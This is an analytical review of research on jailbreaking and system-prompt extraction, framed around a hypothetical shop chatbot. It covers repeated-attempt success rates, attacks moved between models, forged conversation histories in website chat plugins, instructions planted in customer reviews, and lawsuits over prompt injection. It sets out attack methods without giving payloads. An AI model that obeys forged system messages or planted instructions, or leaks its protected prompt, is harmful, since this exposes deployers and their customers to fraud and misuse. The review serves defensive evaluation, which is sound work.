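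Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three targets and came out weakest, but it faced a different attacking model. Franco used the open model Qwen3-32B against the two older targets and a newer open model, Qwen3.8-27B, against Fable 5.1. A better attacker would make any target look weaker, so Franco treats the direction of the difference as defensible but its size as uncertain.

Franco defends the comparison mainly by arguing that a stronger attacker should have improved both kinds of attack about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more. This isn't entirely convincing, because a single rewording depends wholly on how well the attacking model writes, while a search can make up for a poor first draft. Franco also writes at one point that the difference in search success between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 disappears among requests that drew a reply, but the paper's results are 9.7% and 12.1%. Rerunning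 the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but Franco had not done so.

The results also depend on how many of the five judges must agree. Opus 4.8's combined rate is 1.37% if all five must agree and 10.39% if one is enough, and Opus 4.8 looks weakest under the two loosest rules. Fable 5 is the strongest under every rule, but part of its lead comes from empty replies, which it returned for 44% of the prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8.

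### How many queries a success takes

Research on fuzzing aims to reach the same goals with fewer messages. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* reports that its method reached a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than earlier methods. With 25 queries per goal, it succeeded on 84% of goals against GPT-4o and 94% against GPT-3.5. Both targets are old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. The reduction in queries is more important, because a rate limit that stopped earlier methods may not stop one that needs fewer queries.

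In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) measured success at several limits on the number of attempts. Their program evolves invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request, and uses a score from 0 to 5 for each reply to decide what to try next. They ran it on 50 harmful goals against four open models. The table shows the share of goals for which at least one reply scored 4 or more, meaning it gave nearly complete instructions.

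| Open model | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 74% | 90% |

A limit of ten attempts would have blocked most goals against the last model but none against the first. The researchers set the target models to answer without randomness, so the attacker could gain only by varying the prompt. Attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded less often than the formula predicts. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a 40% success rate after ten attempts would imply about 92% after 50, but the measured rate was 74%.

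Many studies try each prompt only once, so they can't measure what an attacker gains by repeating it. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, assume an attacker who can keep trying, but they collected only one randomly sampled reply to each of 250 prompts from seven small open models. Their data can't distinguish a prompt that would have worked on the second try from one that would never have worked. Their judge also rated 62.3% of replies to disguised requests as at least partly harmful but only 7.1% as fully harmful, and they had not yet checked its ratings against human ones.

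### Attacks developed on one model and sent to another

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 attacks that had earned the top score against gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five closed models.

| Closed model | Replies scoring 4 or 5, out of 40 | Replies scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 |

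All five have had successors since. The results still matter for the threat model, because each attack reached the closed model only once.

Transfer depended heavily on the pair of models. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-120b worked on the smaller gpt-oss-20b 72% of the time, but attacks developed on Llama 3.1 70B worked on gpt-oss-120b only 6% of the time. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* partially explains why attacks carry over. It compared the internal signals of refusal in several open models and found that the models largely agreed on which prompts to refuse, with rank correlations often close to 0.9. Such agreement doesn't guarantee transfer, as the two Claude models flatly refused about 25 of the 40 attacks.

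These rates might be lower for the shop, partly because a single judge may be too generous. Only gpt-oss-120b judged the replies, and the researchers had also developed the attacks on it. In six of the eight campaigns for which Franco gives figures, the panel rejected at least 40% of the successes that an initial scoring model had flagged.

Second, the attacks are whole conversations, including invented assistant replies, which a customer at the shop normally can't submit. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues put the same content into a single user message, the average success rate on the open models fell from 97.5% to 73.5%, and the share of top scores fell from 90% to 29%. They did not repeat this comparison on the closed models.

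### What limits the number of attempts

Price does little to limit an attacker with one goal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, an attempt with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents, so a hundred attempts cost $2.80. When the attacker uses the shop's chat window, the shop pays the whole bill, which is more than 2.8 cents per attempt because the model also reads the hidden context.

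Cost limits researchers more than attackers because researchers test thousands of requests. Franco abandoned one campaign against Fable 5.1 after running out of credit. The method used in that campaign could send up to 96 prompts for each of 7,826 requests, or about 750,000 in all. An attacker interested in one request would send at most 96.

Rate limits mostly slow the attacker down. At one message a minute, 100 attempts take less than two hours. A daily cap is stricter, especially if the shop ties it to something harder to replace than an email address.

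Detection can do much more. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each failure has a probability *d* of getting the attacker banned. The chance of success before a ban is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 2% and *d* = 5%, this comes to 29%. If the attacker can open five accounts in turn and the shop doesn't connect them, the chance rises to 82%. An attacker who is never banned will almost certainly succeed eventually.

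Large providers can also make later attempts harder without banning anyone. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra consider context from a user's other conversations and that it treats higher-risk accounts more conservatively. OpenAI has also trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Attempts are then no longer independent, because each failure may lower the next attempt's chance of success. However, the provider may not be able to do this for the shop's customers if all their messages reach it through the shop's single account.

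Anthropic calls its own 200-attempt test "deliberately permissive", arguing that real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk being detected if they keep trying. This is a fair point about indirect injections, where the attacker often can't see whether a planted instruction worked. It is weaker for the shop, where any customer can learn how the assistant behaves by talking to it and can see every reply.

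An attacker who plants instructions can also spread the attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At the 0.07% success rate measured for Fable 5.1, the sender would have about an even chance of compromising at least one assistant, assuming the attempts are independent. Each victim would see only one attempt.

A model update may break an attack that took weeks to develop, but it may also let through one that used to fail, as Fable 5.1 seems to have done with persuasive rewordings. A shop that moves to a new version can't rely on an earlier run of failed attacks, because the bound from the 3/*n* rule applies only to the old model.

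Most of the jailbreak experiments omit these limits. Franco tested bare models and expects a live product's safeguards to reduce success. Niloy and Rahaman ran their models locally, where no provider could suspend them. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues capped the attempts at 100 per goal, but a failed attempt carried no risk of a ban. The budget of 25 queries in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* is only a rough substitute for such limits, since a real shop might stop an attacker after five messages or fail to notice five hundred.

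## Experiments on extracting the system prompt

In two 2026 experiments, researchers tried to extract system prompts from many models. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues looked for a planted secret and succeeded on 82% of their models. *Just Ask* relied on consistency between replies and reports success on 100%, but the 82% is stronger evidence.

### A planted secret in 363 models

In an experiment called Nevan, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested the 363 distinct models that OpenRouter listed on 6 October 2026. Every model received the same system prompt, which contained a secret string and a firm instruction never to reveal it in any form. A human researcher steered the attacking agent, which ran on a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. After each reply, a program reported to the agent whether the attack had succeeded but blanked out the string, so that the agent could not carry it from one target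 to the next.

The secret leaked from 296 models, including the one the agent itself ran on. The researchers discarded 17 others that they could not test, for instance because a model produced only audio or required an age check. The remaining 50, which they list as pending, answered normally but never revealed the secret. Excluding the discarded models, 86% leaked it.

Most of the successes took little effort. Methods that the researchers had specified or prepared early on accounted for 234 of them, a literature search added two, and the agent found 59 more on its own. The researcher then steered the agent through the remaining models, which took about 2,700 conversations and produced one more success.

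The 50 pending models include many of the newest ones from the large developers, and about half are OpenAI's.

| Developer | Secret came out | Secret did not come out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
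| Nous Research | Hermes 3 70B, Hermes 4 405B | Hermes 3 405B |

Newer models generally did better, with some exceptions. Three of GPT-5's successors leaked the secret, although GPT-5 did not, and Hermes 4 405B leaked it, although the earlier Hermes 3 405B did not.

The overall figure of eight in ten therefore depends heavily on which models the catalogue included. OpenRouter lists many small, old and specialised models, including some for role-play, and each counts once however few people use it. The figure is a poor guide to the risk for a shop that rents one of the newest models from a large developer.

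### Why a capture gives no leak rate

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stopped targeting a model once it had revealed the string, so a model that leaks on every second request and one that leaks once in 500 each count as one capture. The number of attempts also varied widely: 116 models revealed the string with the first method, while the hardest ones were tested in dozens of conversations. The researchers did not repeat attempts systematically and report no confidence intervals, so their results do not provide a value of *p* for the repeated-attempts formula.

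For the same reason, the results do not show which methods work best. They count every model the first method succeeded on as a success for that method alone, including any on which a later method would have succeeded as easily.

A capture shows that the model followed a user's request over an explicit instruction in the system prompt at least once. That is enough to justify keeping passwords out of the prompt, because a password needs to leak only once. The shop can't tell from a capture how long an attacker would need or whether a daily cap on messages would help.

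The results for the 50 pending models are also hard to interpret, because the final phase averaged about 40 conversations per model. Even if those conversations had been alike and independent, 40 conversations without a leak would rule out only leak rates above roughly 7% per conversation.

### From a bare model to a live application

Nevan's attacker had some advantages over an outsider attacking the shop. It knew what the secret looked like and learned after every reply whether it had succeeded. No filter checked the replies, and nobody watched for repeated failures. The shop could compare each reply with its system prompt and block close matches. That would stop a word-for-word leak, though probably not a good paraphrase.

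The planted string also had no meaning. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that a model may guard an API key or a patient record more carefully than a code whose purpose nobody has explained. *Just Ask* offers a hint of this. Its researchers planted API keys and tokens in earlier versions of their defence test but stopped, partly because the secrets "proved impractical to extract". The two studies used different models and methods, so comparing them can't settle the question.

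In other ways, Nevan's attacker had a harder task. Only the exact string counted, so the test missed partial, encoded and reworded leaks. Someone who wants to know the shop's refund threshold could use a paraphrase. The model was also strictly instructed to protect the string, whereas a typical prompt may not mark its refund rules as confidential.

Tests on live applications avoid some of these problems, but their results vary. A survey of nearly 15,000 custom GPTs (chatbots that users build on ChatGPT) found that most were vulnerable to prompt extraction. The security firm Quarkslab, however, reported an engagement in which the prompt did not leak.

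### How *Just Ask* measured success

The agent in *Just Ask* attacked 41 models, choosing for each from 28 approaches that the researchers had designed by hand. Some approaches were single messages and others were whole conversations. The agent favoured approaches that had already worked on the same target and gave a bonus to those it had seldom tried. Only its choice among the approaches changed, and the approaches stayed fixed, although the paper calls the system "self-evolving".

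One message was enough to extract the system prompt from 33 of the 41 models. Closed models, which are available only through an API, took an average of 4.8 turns. Models with public weights took 2.4, and community fine-tunes, which are public models that other people have trained further, took 1.3. The paper attributes the difference to commercial investment in safety.

To measure consistency, the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measured how close two lists were with cosine similarity. This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. The consistency score is

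*C* = ½ [sim(*a*₁, *a*₂) + sim(*a*, *b*)],

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are two replies to the same approach, and *a* and *b* are replies to different approaches. An extraction counted as successful if *C* was at least 0.7.

### What the 100% figure means

All 41 models reached the 0.7 threshold, though the lowest score was only 0.715. The researchers chose this threshold after looking at how the scores were distributed, and a stricter one changes the result considerably.

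| Required consistency | Successful extractions, out of 41 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 46.3% |

According to the caption of the full results table, the researchers recorded the first kind of similarity score for two models and the second kind for 32, but the table lists both scores for all 41 models.

Moving the threshold wouldn't solve the main problem, because agreement between replies doesn't prove that either contains the real system prompt. In the paper's own example of a successful extraction, two replies with a similarity of 0.891 agree on the name of the model's developer, its aim to be helpful, harmless and honest, and its refusal to help with illegal activities. Almost any commercial assistant could describe itself this way from training alone, and two such descriptions would naturally be similar.

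By the paper's own grading, 68% of the extractions were weak, containing a basic identity and generic guidelines. Another 29% contained detailed structure and specific rules. Only one model, Grok, returned actual prompt text.

It is also unclear whether most of these models had a system prompt to extract. The researchers accessed them through OpenRouter's API, where the caller normally writes the system prompt and can leave it out. A provider may add hidden instructions, but *Just Ask* doesn't say whether any did or whether the researchers set a prompt themselves. The doubt is greatest for the 29 models that were open or community fine-tunes, since any company can host those without adding instructions. If there was no prompt, the agent recovered a description that the model had learned in training.

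Some of the replies clearly came from training. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the approach. *Just Ask* plausibly attributes this to contamination from training on other companies' models, but the same explanation could cover much of the other text that the paper counts as extracted. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document it could quote. The paper records this as a partial extraction and a later attempt as a success, although the denial may have been correct.

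*Just Ask* does not report running the same test on models known to have no system prompt. If those models also scored above 0.7, the score would be measuring how consistently a model describes itself. Without that control, the 100% result in *Just Ask* is good evidence that the models described themselves fairly consistently, but weak evidence that the system prompts of 41 developers were extracted.

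### Comparisons with known prompts

The better evidence in *Just Ask* comes from products whose real prompts the researchers could read.

| Target | Where the real prompt came from | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A part of Claude Code | Decompiled software package | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI's public release | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Open source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | Open source code | 0.67 |

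Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its main agent passes work to subagents, each with its own system prompt, and the comparison concerns the prompt of the subagent that explores a user's files. The extracted text was worded differently from the original but contained the same rule against changing files. Unlike most of the 41 tests, this was a real extraction from a deployed application. But the original could be recovered from software that users install on their own computers, so Anthropic could hardly have relied on keeping it secret.

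Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, scored below 0.7, the threshold the paper used for consistency elsewhere. The paper also reports scores of 0.62 to 0.68 for three closed products, including the coding tool Cursor, but doesn't identify the prompts used for comparison.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt in controlled conversations. This supports using consistency as a rough guide to accuracy when a prompt exists, but not as evidence that one exists, because every model in those conversations had been given a prompt.

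Similarity scores also make it hard to tell how much text leaked. Two passages about the same coding tool will be fairly similar even if one omits an important rule. For the shop, an extraction with the right tone and returns policy but the wrong refund threshold might score well and still be useless to a fraudster.

The researchers also tested how much the agent's strategy mattered. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and compared the full system with an agent that just asked for the prompt. The plain request scored about 0.80 whether the agent had three, five or ten attempts. The full system did slightly worse than that with three attempts, scoring 0.76, but scored 0.87 with five and 0.89 with ten.

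### Instructions not to reveal the prompt

*Just Ask* also tested whether a developer can protect a prompt by adding instructions to it. The simple defence was one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The attack-aware defence was about 2,500 characters long. It described the kinds of attack the agent would use and told the model how to respond. The scores below show how similar the extracted text was to the test prompt.

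| Model | No defence | Simple | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the simple instruction reduced similarity by 6.0% and the attack-aware instruction reduced it by 18.4%. The simple instruction did not help for Opus 4.5, where similarity rose slightly.

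These percentages probably don't measure how much of the prompt the defences protected. An 18.4% fall in similarity, for example, doesn't mean that 18.4% less information leaked. The researchers built the test prompts from what they had extracted from the same models earlier, so a model that ignored its test prompt and described itself from training might still produce text quite close to that prompt. Nobody knows what score a complete refusal to reveal the prompt would have received, so the paper's finding that all scores stayed above 0.5 doesn't prove that substantial information leaked.

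The attack-aware defence also had an advantage because the developer knew the attacker's whole list of approaches. *Just Ask* calls the result the practical upper bound for protection by instructions, but a test of one long instruction can't establish an upper bound. The results do agree with Nevan that telling a model to keep its prompt secret is unreliable protection. Nevan's system prompt also contained a strict instruction, and 296 models broke it.

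### What a leaked prompt is worth

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications, renaming the entry on system prompt leakage "Hidden Context Exposure" and widening it to cover all hidden context, including tool schemas and retrieved policy text. The entry advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it and to treat none of it as secret, as the security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

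According to the entry, exposure matters mainly because it makes other attacks more effective. An attacker who knows the rules can target them with a prompt injection, and one who has read the tool schemas knows which functions are worth trying to reach. Severity ranges from informational to critical, the rating for disclosures that help an attacker run code on the developer's systems or steal large amounts of data.

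How much a leak would harm the shop would depend on what the prompt contains and what the surrounding code enforces. Leaking the instructions on tone would do almost no harm. Leaking the schema for the order-lookup tool would help an attacker only if the code did not check who owns an order. Code can stop the model from exceeding the refund threshold, but a dishonest customer who knows the figure can keep each false claim just below it. If the prompt contained a password, leaking it would be a breach even without any further attack on the model.

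*Just Ask* similarly describes prompt extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks. The argument is sensible, but neither *Just Ask* nor Nevan measured how much a stolen prompt raises the success rate of those attacks. An attacker may also not need the prompt, since a customer can ask for an unauthorised refund without knowing the wording of the shop's rules.

### Companies that publish their prompts

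Some developers publish their system prompts. xAI put Grok's on GitHub, and the prompts of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are available with their source code. Publication lets users check what a company has told its model to do, and it lets outside testers look for mistakes without first taking days to extract the prompt. It also gives the company a strong reason to enforce important rules in code, because attackers can read the prompt too.

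A private prompt may still end up on the internet. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe GitHub collections of prompts that strangers extracted from more than 30 AI products, including Cursor and the coding agent Devin. Readers of these collections usually can't compare an extracted prompt with the original, and *Just Ask* faced the same difficulty.

Publishing a system prompt also lets competitors copy wording that took months to refine and lets attackers read every exception to a rule. The harm is small for a prompt that mostly sets the tone and larger for one that contains specialist knowledge.

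### The dispute over trade secrets

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for medical professionals, takes the opposite view of its prompt. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in a federal court in Massachusetts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get access, then carried out dozens of prompt injection attacks.

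In its complaint, OpenEvidence describes the information that Pathway sought as proprietary and a trade secret, and argues that the messages were designed to subvert the system's safeguards. The company reasoned that a rival with the prompt could take away its competitive advantage. On this view, a prompt is still a secret even after someone extracts it, if a user can obtain it only by lying about their profession and tricking the model.

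In its motion to dismiss, Pathway (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or properly alleged that Pathway misappropriated one. It also argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, doesn't apply to public websites.

US law does not protect information as a trade secret if others can readily ascertain it by proper means. The law firm Troutman (2025) asked whether details that a chatbot freely gives out can still qualify. The answer may depend on whether prompt injection counts as a proper means, like studying a product one has bought, or as a form of deception. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* compares a successful attack to the spy-film trick of drugging someone to make them reveal secrets, which would favour OpenEvidence.

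The court never decided the Pathway suit. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025 without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again, and planned to pursue them against Doximity. OpenEvidence also settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

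The Doximity case lasted a year longer. According to the Taiwanese news report *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), Doximity denied the allegations and made counterclaims, including one for defamation. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim but continued to allege computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. In January 2026 the judge allowed both companies' claims to proceed, and in October they settled while still exchanging evidence. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) also reports the settlement.

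The lawsuits are limited evidence about attackers because their central allegations never reached trial. They also do not establish that anyone obtained the prompt, and Chambers discusses only what would have followed if Pathway had obtained it. However, they point to an attacker the experiments leave out, a competitor with expert knowledge of the product and a commercial reason to want the prompt itself.

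A company can follow OWASP's advice when it designs its software and still bring a trade-secret claim after a theft, but the two positions are hard to reconcile. The defendant could cite experiments such as Nevan to argue that prompts are easy to obtain. The shop's claim would be weaker than OpenEvidence's because anyone can open the shop's chat window without pretending to be a doctor. A claim for breach of the shop's terms of use would not require the prompt to be a trade secret, but the shop would first have to identify the customer.

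## Surveys of chatbots on public websites

Researchers have to find and examine live applications to learn how many have a particular weakness, because tests on bare models can't show this. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined chatbots that small organisations add to their websites with third-party plugins. These ready-made plugins put a chat window on a page and pass the messages to a commercial language model. The shop could have built its assistant this way.

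The attacker in this survey can edit the whole request that the browser sends, including the parts outside the message box. None of the five papers compared earlier includes this ability in its threat model.

### How the researchers found 10,417 sites

Kaya and colleagues first searched the plugin marketplace of WordPress, the most common software for building websites, and got 116 results. They kept seven and excluded the rest for reasons such as being installed on fewer than 50 sites or writing articles instead of chatting. Through search engines and comparison articles, they found ten more plugins that work on any site. They left out enterprise services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to these flaws, so the results don't cover large companies that use them.

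Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's code. The researchers looked for the markers in the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive with pages from 38.3 million domains, and found them on 10,417 sites. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474.

The survey's headline figures count sites with a marker, whether or not the chatbot works, so they somewhat overestimate the number of live applications. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 sites chosen at random from the list. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still had the marker, 162 displayed a chatbot, and 125 had one that answered. Of the 37 chatbots that didn't answer, 13 had used up their OpenAI quota. The working share was 62.5%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so between 5,800 and 7,200 of the listed sites probably had a working chatbot.

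### Conversation history in the visitor's browser

A language model does not retain earlier messages, so the application has to supply the conversation history each time. Some plugins store it on a server or with the model provider. Eight of the 17 store it in the visitor's browser, which sends all or part of it back with every new message. Kaya and colleagues found that none of the eight checked whether the history was genuine.

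An outsider who can only type into the chat controls the next user message. One who can edit the request and resend it can also rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. With seven of the eight plugins, this outsider can also add messages labelled as system instructions. The developer's system prompt remains, but the model also receives the outsider's instructions, which appear to have the same authority.

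Both outsiders have black-box access, but their power depends on where the plugin developer chose to keep the conversation. That choice also affects how some of the jailbreak results apply to real sites. A visitor to a site with one of these eight plugins could submit the invented conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used as attacks, without having to fit them into one user message.

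About 8,000 of the listed sites used the eight plugins. The researchers measured the share of chatbots that worked for three of the plugins, which were on about 6,800 sites. The shares were 76%, 53% and 96%, which implies about 4,700 working chatbots in total.

Developers can easily end up with this design. *Send Custom Body from useChat*, a documentation page for the AI SDK toolkit for building chat interfaces, says that the browser sends all messages to the server by default, but developers can choose to send only the last one. Sending the history is harmless if the server ignores or verifies it. Another AI SDK page, *Chatbot message persistence*, tells developers to validate messages that contain tool calls or custom data before passing them to the model. But a message can have the right format even if the assistant never wrote it.

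### A test on 300 live chatbots

Kaya and colleagues used the flaw to try to collect system prompts from 300 randomly chosen sites running the most popular plugin. Simply asking for the prompt worked on 1% of them. A forged system message worked on 56% and a forged assistant message on 55%. In total, they obtained prompts from 219 chatbots, or 73%.

Editing the request accounts for only part of the rise from 1% to 56%. The forged messages differed from the plain request in wording as well as role, because they included an instruction designed to extract the prompt and the plain request did not.

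The researchers did not have the original system prompts for comparison, so they counted a reply as a leak if at least three of its sentences looked like part of one, for example by assigning the model a role or setting rules for it. A model could invent text like that, which was also a problem for *Just Ask*. In this survey, however, 76% of the extracted prompts contained more than four-fifths of a known template, usually one that the plugin's developer supplied, and 31% were exact copies. A model is unlikely to invent a supplier's template word for word, so most of these extractions were probably real. An attacker would gain little from them, because most site owners had only added details such as a name or contact information to public text.

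The site owners hadn't commissioned this test. The researchers put their contact details in every request, let owners opt out and avoided making lasting changes to the sites.

### What editing adds to typing

For a fairer comparison, Kaya and colleagues built a laboratory copy of such a chatbot, a sales assistant for water bottles. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three system prompts based on those they had found. The first set few limits, the second firmly told the model to stay in its role, and the third also banned coding. The attacker had three aims: to extract the system prompt, to get the assistant to write code, and to make it send a workplace notification containing the attacker's link to the wrong channel. The researchers ran each combination ten times per model.

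| Attacker's aim | System prompt | Typed user message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the prompt | Few limits | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Extract the prompt | Firm | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| Extract the prompt | Firm, no coding | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Get code written | Few limits | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Get code written | Firm | 0% | 38% | 62% |
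| Get code written | Firm, no coding | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Few limits | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Firm | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Firm, no coding | 37% | 71% | 60% |

An application keeps role boundaries intact when a visitor's text can reach the model only as a user message. In their summary, Kaya and colleagues report that unauthorised tasks such as coding succeeded in 25–100% of cases when the boundaries were broken and in 0–25% when they were intact. The averages in their table are a little lower, at 15–98% and 0–10%. The table's last column covers only five models, because Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message. Typed requests for code never succeeded on those five models.

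The paper also reports that forging the conversation history makes unintended behaviour three to eight times as likely, but that range doesn't fit all of the results equally well. The ratio can't be calculated where typed messages never worked, and for the notification tool a forged assistant message was at most twice as effective as a typed one.

The strong effect of the role label is slightly surprising, since Ye and colleagues found that role tags hardly changed how a small open model represented text internally. However, Kaya and colleagues measured the behaviour of commercial models, some of which are trained to give system messages priority. Their typed attack also combined two messages into one, so the label wasn't the only thing that changed.

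Firmer system prompts reduced the success rate of typed coding requests from 10% to zero, and an explicit ban on coding reduced the success rate of forged system messages from 98% to 24%. Firmer prompts did not visibly protect the notification tool, where the success rate of forged assistant messages rose from 48% to 71%, though with ten runs per model, some of that rise may be chance. Kaya and colleagues conclude that the strength of the system prompt is largely separate from the strength of a tool's own instructions. When they had a language model rewrite the tool instructions to forbid misuse, attack success fell by 40–75%. The conference reviewers pointed out that the effect against attackers who adapt to the new instructions remains unclear.

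For attacks on the tool, success depended more on the model than on the ability to edit requests. Typed messages succeeded in all 90 attempts against Google's models, 32 of 90 against Anthropic's and 2 of 150 against OpenAI's. All 11 models have since had successors, so these rates are weak evidence about sites that use current models. Unlike the five earlier papers, the experiment does include a hostile customer with access to a tool, and on some models this customer needed only the chat box.

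### Tools and customer reviews on live sites

Few of the surveyed chatbots had tools that an attacker could misuse. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots with active tools among the plugin's roughly 7,600 sites, or about 2%. The most common tools were web search and appointment booking. Another 42 chatbots used tools that the site's developers had built, for purposes such as tracking orders. The researchers didn't probe those because a test could have triggered real actions, so the survey doesn't show whether the code behind a tool like the shop's order lookup checks who is asking.

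Fifteen of the plugins can copy text from the owner's website for the chatbot to use, without separating what staff wrote from what visitors wrote. The researchers examined 100 random e-commerce sites with a working chatbot. Forty-one accepted reviews or comments, 36 displayed them on product pages, and on 13 the chatbot could repeat details from them. Anyone who can post a review on those 13 sites can plant instructions for the model. The true share may be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

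### Two surveys of typed attacks

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, surveyed chatbots that users had built on ChatGPT. They sampled 5% of a list of 349,000 and found 14,904 still available. A program sent these chatbots a fixed prompt for each of seven threats and recorded whether the prompt worked. According to the abstract, 92.20% of the chatbots revealed their system prompt.

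The researchers tested fewer chatbots than this suggests. More than 10,000 of the chatbots were in two categories, "Other" and uncategorised, and the researchers tested only 200 from each. The counts in the paper add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,650 chatbots, which gives the 92.90% in the main text. The smaller samples barely affect the estimate, because chatbots in these two categories leaked about as often as the rest.

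Other studies had similar results. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported that most of the chatbots it tested gave up their system prompts and uploaded files, and Ogundoyin and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which nearly 90% of more than 7,000 chatbots leaked. Most custom GPTs of that period probably did not keep their prompts secret. But the 2025 survey used a list from March 2024, so its results are poor evidence about chatbots built on today's models.

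Ogundoyin and colleagues tested custom GPTs with a prompt designed for extraction, while Kaya and colleagues' baseline for website chatbots was a plain request, which led only 1% to reveal their prompts. These results therefore don't show that custom GPTs leak 90 times as readily as website chatbots. A fair comparison would send the same prompt to both groups.

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023) describes the first well-known test of this sort. The researchers attacked 36 commercial applications using only their public endpoints, without knowing the prompts or models behind them. In a pilot study, existing attacks had partly succeeded on only two of ten applications. The researchers then built HouYi, an automated tool that adjusts its attacks according to the replies, and found 31 of the 36 applications vulnerable.

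Liu and colleagues counted an application as vulnerable if at least one of five aims succeeded. One aim was getting the application to write code or an email, which may be ordinary use for a general chatbot. Prompt extraction succeeded on 13 applications, and many of the others may have had no conventional prompt to extract. Liu and colleagues chose the applications from an online directory, partly because they were easy to access, so the 31 out of 36 found vulnerable is not an estimate of the rate among commercial applications in general.

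This small study has better evidence than the larger ones in one respect, because the researchers checked their findings with the companies. Ten vendors confirmed them, including Notion, whose note-taking software had over 20 million users. The explanations for why five applications resisted involve how they were built rather than better-worded system prompts. Three used models specialised for a single task, one processed the model's output heavily before displaying it, and one combined several kinds of model.

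### Disclosure and signs of abuse

Surveys like these can show how common a weakness is, at least in the population they sample, but not whether anyone exploited it, because the only attacks they record are the researchers' own. Kaya and colleagues report one hint of real abuse. After their report, the most popular plugin adopted system prompts that explicitly ban coding, which they think was probably a response to complaints from its users. Even if they are right, the abusers may simply have typed their requests without exploiting the weakness.

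Most site owners would have had trouble noticing a forged history. At the time, none of the eight plugins showed any sign of one in its dashboard. With three of them, the owner could have found the forged messages in the logs of their account with the model provider. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

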